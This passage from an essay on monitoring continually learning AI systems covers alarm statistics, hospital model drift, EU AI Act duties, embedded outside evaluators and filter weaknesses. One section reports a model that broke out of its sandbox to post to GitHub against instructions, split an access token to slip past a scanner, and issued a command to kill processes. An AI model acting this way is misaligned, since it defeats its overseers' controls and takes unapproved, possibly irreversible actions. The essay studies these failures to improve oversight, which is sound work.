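The alarm goes off in week 3. The ordinary 5% test would have raised it in week 2, when the evidence was still weak, so the protection against false alarms delays it by a week.

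A single running product is slow to detect a rise in the rate after a long safe period, because the gambler loses money while the system is safe. After 29 weeks at 2% she has almost nothing left, and if the rate then rises to 6%, she typically needs about 22 weeks to reach $20. The developer can avoid this delay by splitting the dollar into 52 equal stakes and starting a new bet with one of them each week. The stake for week 30 has to grow 1,040-fold to reach $20 by itself, but at a 6% rate this takes only about three weeks. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%.

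Such an alarm means that the harmful-compliance rate on these requests is probably too high. It doesn't show why, and it can't detect harms that the requests don't cover.

### What hospitals have learned

Hospitals' years of experience with prediction software show why monitoring is hard even when the software does not learn after release. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the program was raising false alerts. Staff can see a flood of alerts within days, but a gradual loss of accuracy is harder to notice because they have to wait to learn which patients became ill.

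*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötleş, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured a decline in the performance of a model that predicts which patients will catch an infection in hospital. The study compared the model's live performance on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021 with an earlier test on records from the year before. The chance that the model ranked an infected patient above an uninfected one hardly changed, from 77.8% to 76.7%. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and the 95% intervals for the two scores were far apart. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have seen almost no decline.

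To find the cause, they also ran the model on the research database's version of the same year's records. Most of the drop in performance came from differences between the live data and the tidier data in the research database, and less came from changes in patients and care. Retraining the model on newer patients would therefore have been the wrong first response. An AI developer who sees a decline should likewise check the surrounding software before attributing it to what the model has learned.

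When doctors act on a model's predictions, patients' outcomes become a misleading measure of its accuracy. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of getting worse without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent half of the 40 expected cases, so only 20 patients get worse. The model now appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If it learned from these outcomes, it would lower its estimates, doctors might stop treating similar patients, and more of them would get worse. A monitor therefore has to record what people did after each prediction as well as the outcome.

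### Present practice and the law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how organisations monitor AI after release. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects.

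Participants in the workshops agreed more on the need for monitoring than on how to do it. They reported that they lacked trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and had no clear plan for handling anomalies. They also complained that people largely ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. Each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria for inclusion, and one participant observed that which incidents get recorded depends heavily on news coverage. These are participants' opinions, so they don't show how many companies monitor badly, but they suggest that specialists had not yet settled basic questions about monitoring.

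Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use, once those rules apply. A provider must follow a written monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. Neither article sets a testing schedule, a statistical method or a level of decline at which learning must stop, so a provider could formally comply with a plan that would take months to reveal a problem.

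Under Article 73, a provider generally has up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, with shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. A system that updates every hour could change 360 times in that period. Investigators would be examining a different system from the one that did the harm, unless the provider had saved the system's state at the time of the incident. The provider could solve this with few resources by automatically saving a copy after every alarm.

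### A model that worked around its restrictions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how monitoring led the company to pause use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored access to it, and withdrew that access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

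Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted its work on GitHub.

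In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a secret string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. It openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that actions can look acceptable individually but together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

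The company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, which had been a weakness. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over several weeks.

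The incidents show why a test has to last as long as the work it represents. Real use may not have been the only way to find them, since the GitHub case happened during an internal evaluation. The evidence that the new safeguards work is thin. OpenAI gives neither the number of replays nor the share of misbehaviour it caught, and the replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. Judging severity by the damage done understates the danger of such actions.

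The model's long-term learning didn't cause this problem, but a system that also learns could add to it, for example by saving the token trick to its memory and reusing it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check an account like OpenAI's without access to the company's records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). His promise followed news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

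In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, though it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three access levels, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

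A separate METR project, begun before the September pledge, shows that evaluators with deep access can reach conclusions that readers still struggle to check. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He may well be right, but readers still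 have to rely on METR's judgement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An alarm limit is of little use if two careful groups can disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a system has passed it.

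In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four evaluators (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the reward.

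Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such attempts (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026),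 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

That seems a fair reading of the terms, though the programmes are too new to judge by their results. Two problems would remain even with full employee access. The companies choose their own evaluators, and so far OpenAI's assignments with published dates last weeks or months. Such short assignments are a problem because, as Barez points out in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, auditing a system that keeps learning requires continuing access to its training data, updates and current weights.

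### Are output filters enough?

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that monitors may become less reliable as a model changes, because developers calibrate them on the released copy. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might later raise alarms about things the model has learned to handle well, or miss new kinds of failure. The filters that many developers already run to block harmful outputs may therefore not make up for changes in the model behind them.

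The strength of this objection depends on what the monitor reads. A filter that reads only the finished text doesn't depend directly on the model's internals. Working ransomware is the same program whether the released assistant or a later version wrote it, so a filter that recognises it in one case should recognise it in the other. A filter that reads the model's embeddings is much more fragile, as Sahoo and colleagues showed with shifts of about one degree.

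Even a text filter can become less effective if the model starts producing harmful outputs in an unfamiliar form. OpenAI's token scanner, for example, worked until a more persistent model split the token in two. That change came from a new model rather than from learning in use, but a learning system rewarded for finishing tasks could plausibly learn to do the same.

The usual statistics, such as the number of blocked outputs, can hide a decline in a filter's performance. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 harmful outputs a month and its filter catches 95% of them, blocking 950 and letting 50 through. If the assistant's outputs change so that the filter catches only 80%, it blocks 800 and lets 200 through. Blocked outputs have fallen by 16%, which looks like an improvement, but four times as many harmful outputs now reach users. Reviewers can detect this only by checking outputs that the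 filter let through.

Filters are worth keeping, and a developer can recalibrate them on current outputs. But filters alone aren't a sufficient defence for a system that keeps learning, and a text filter doesn't cover a robot's movements.

### Checking the mechanisms behind refusals

Barez's alternative is to check whether the mechanisms behind refusals remain intact after each update. This depends on interpretability research, which tries to identify the features (patterns of internal activity) that produce a behaviour.

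Barez expects checking perhaps 50 features to have three advantages over testing answers, though the tools for it don't exist yet. It would take fewer resources than sampling from an endless range of prompts, so it could run after every batch of updates. It might also give earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the assistant failed many tests.

Early warning would be the most valuable of these but is also the least certain. An update might leave the refusal features intact but change what activates them, so that the assistant no longer recognises certain requests as harmful. The check would then pass even though the assistant refused less often. The network might also learn to refuse in a different way, so that the old features fade and the check raises a false alarm.

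The hair-trigger models of Bakman and colleagues are harder to catch. They refused harmful requests before the update, so they may well have had a working refusal mechanism. A check for that mechanism could have passed them, as the ordinary tests would have. A tester would need to find out how training affects the mechanism.

Developers could test the idea now by measuring the refusal features and the refusal rate in saved versions of a model, to see whether the features reliably weaken before the refusal rate falls. Until someone shows this, it makes more sense to use an internal check as a quick way to decide when to run behavioural tests than to use it in place of them. ITPro reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs at OpenAI, which may provide some relevant experience.

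### What can be undone

Stored memory is the easiest to repair. If an assistant has saved the note "this team has permission to attack its clients' servers", somebody can delete it. But deleting it does not remove other notes the assistant may have written while that one was in its context, such as a procedure for attacking servers quickly. If the software records which notes were in the context when the assistant saved each new one, the developer can find and review those later notes too.

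If a model's weights have changed in a way that makes it behave harmfully, undoing the change means going back to an earlier version, which can also erase a lot of useful learning. Suppose an assistant updates every hour, and investigators trace its insecure code to corrections from ten days ago. Going back means discarding 240 updates. A developer who kept the training examples could repeat those updates without the bad corrections, which would take 40 hours at ten minutes each. Even then, many of the remaining examples would come from users reacting to the faulty version.

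Pausing learning quickly limits how much has to be undone. The automatic circuit-breakers that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest could pause learning within minutes, but false alarms would also trigger them. A pause is usually easy to reverse, so it makes sense to automate pausing and leave a decision such as whether to discard ten days of learning to a person.

Restoring the software doesn't undo what the system has already done outside it. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The submission disclosed a useful training method, but it could as easily have disclosed a customer's medical records. An injury caused by a robot can't be undone either. For irreversible actions, a limit or human approval beforehand is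 therefore more useful than any alarm afterwards.

### Privacy and access

Nearly every part of the programme requires someone to store or read information that users might prefer to keep private. Reviewers read real sessions, and a copy of a personal assistant contains everything its owner has told it. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Summaries of many conversations protect individuals better but can hide the one exchange that explains a failure. Removing names doesn't always make users anonymous, because timestamps and activity records can identify them.

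Keeping the ability to reverse updates also conflicts with protecting users' data. A developer has to keep the training examples to repeat past updates, and has to keep old versions of the system to restore them. If a user asks the developer to delete their data, backup copies and any weights trained on the data may still contain it. Storing examples and old versions for less time protects users but limits how far back the developer can go.

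Sharing data with outside evaluators is harder still. Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid a company from sharing activity logs that contain personal data unless it has consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Anthropic's arrangement with METR excludes customer data, according to CNA. This is a reasonable protection for customers, but even evaluators with the deepest access must then rely on the company's account of what happens in customers' conversations.
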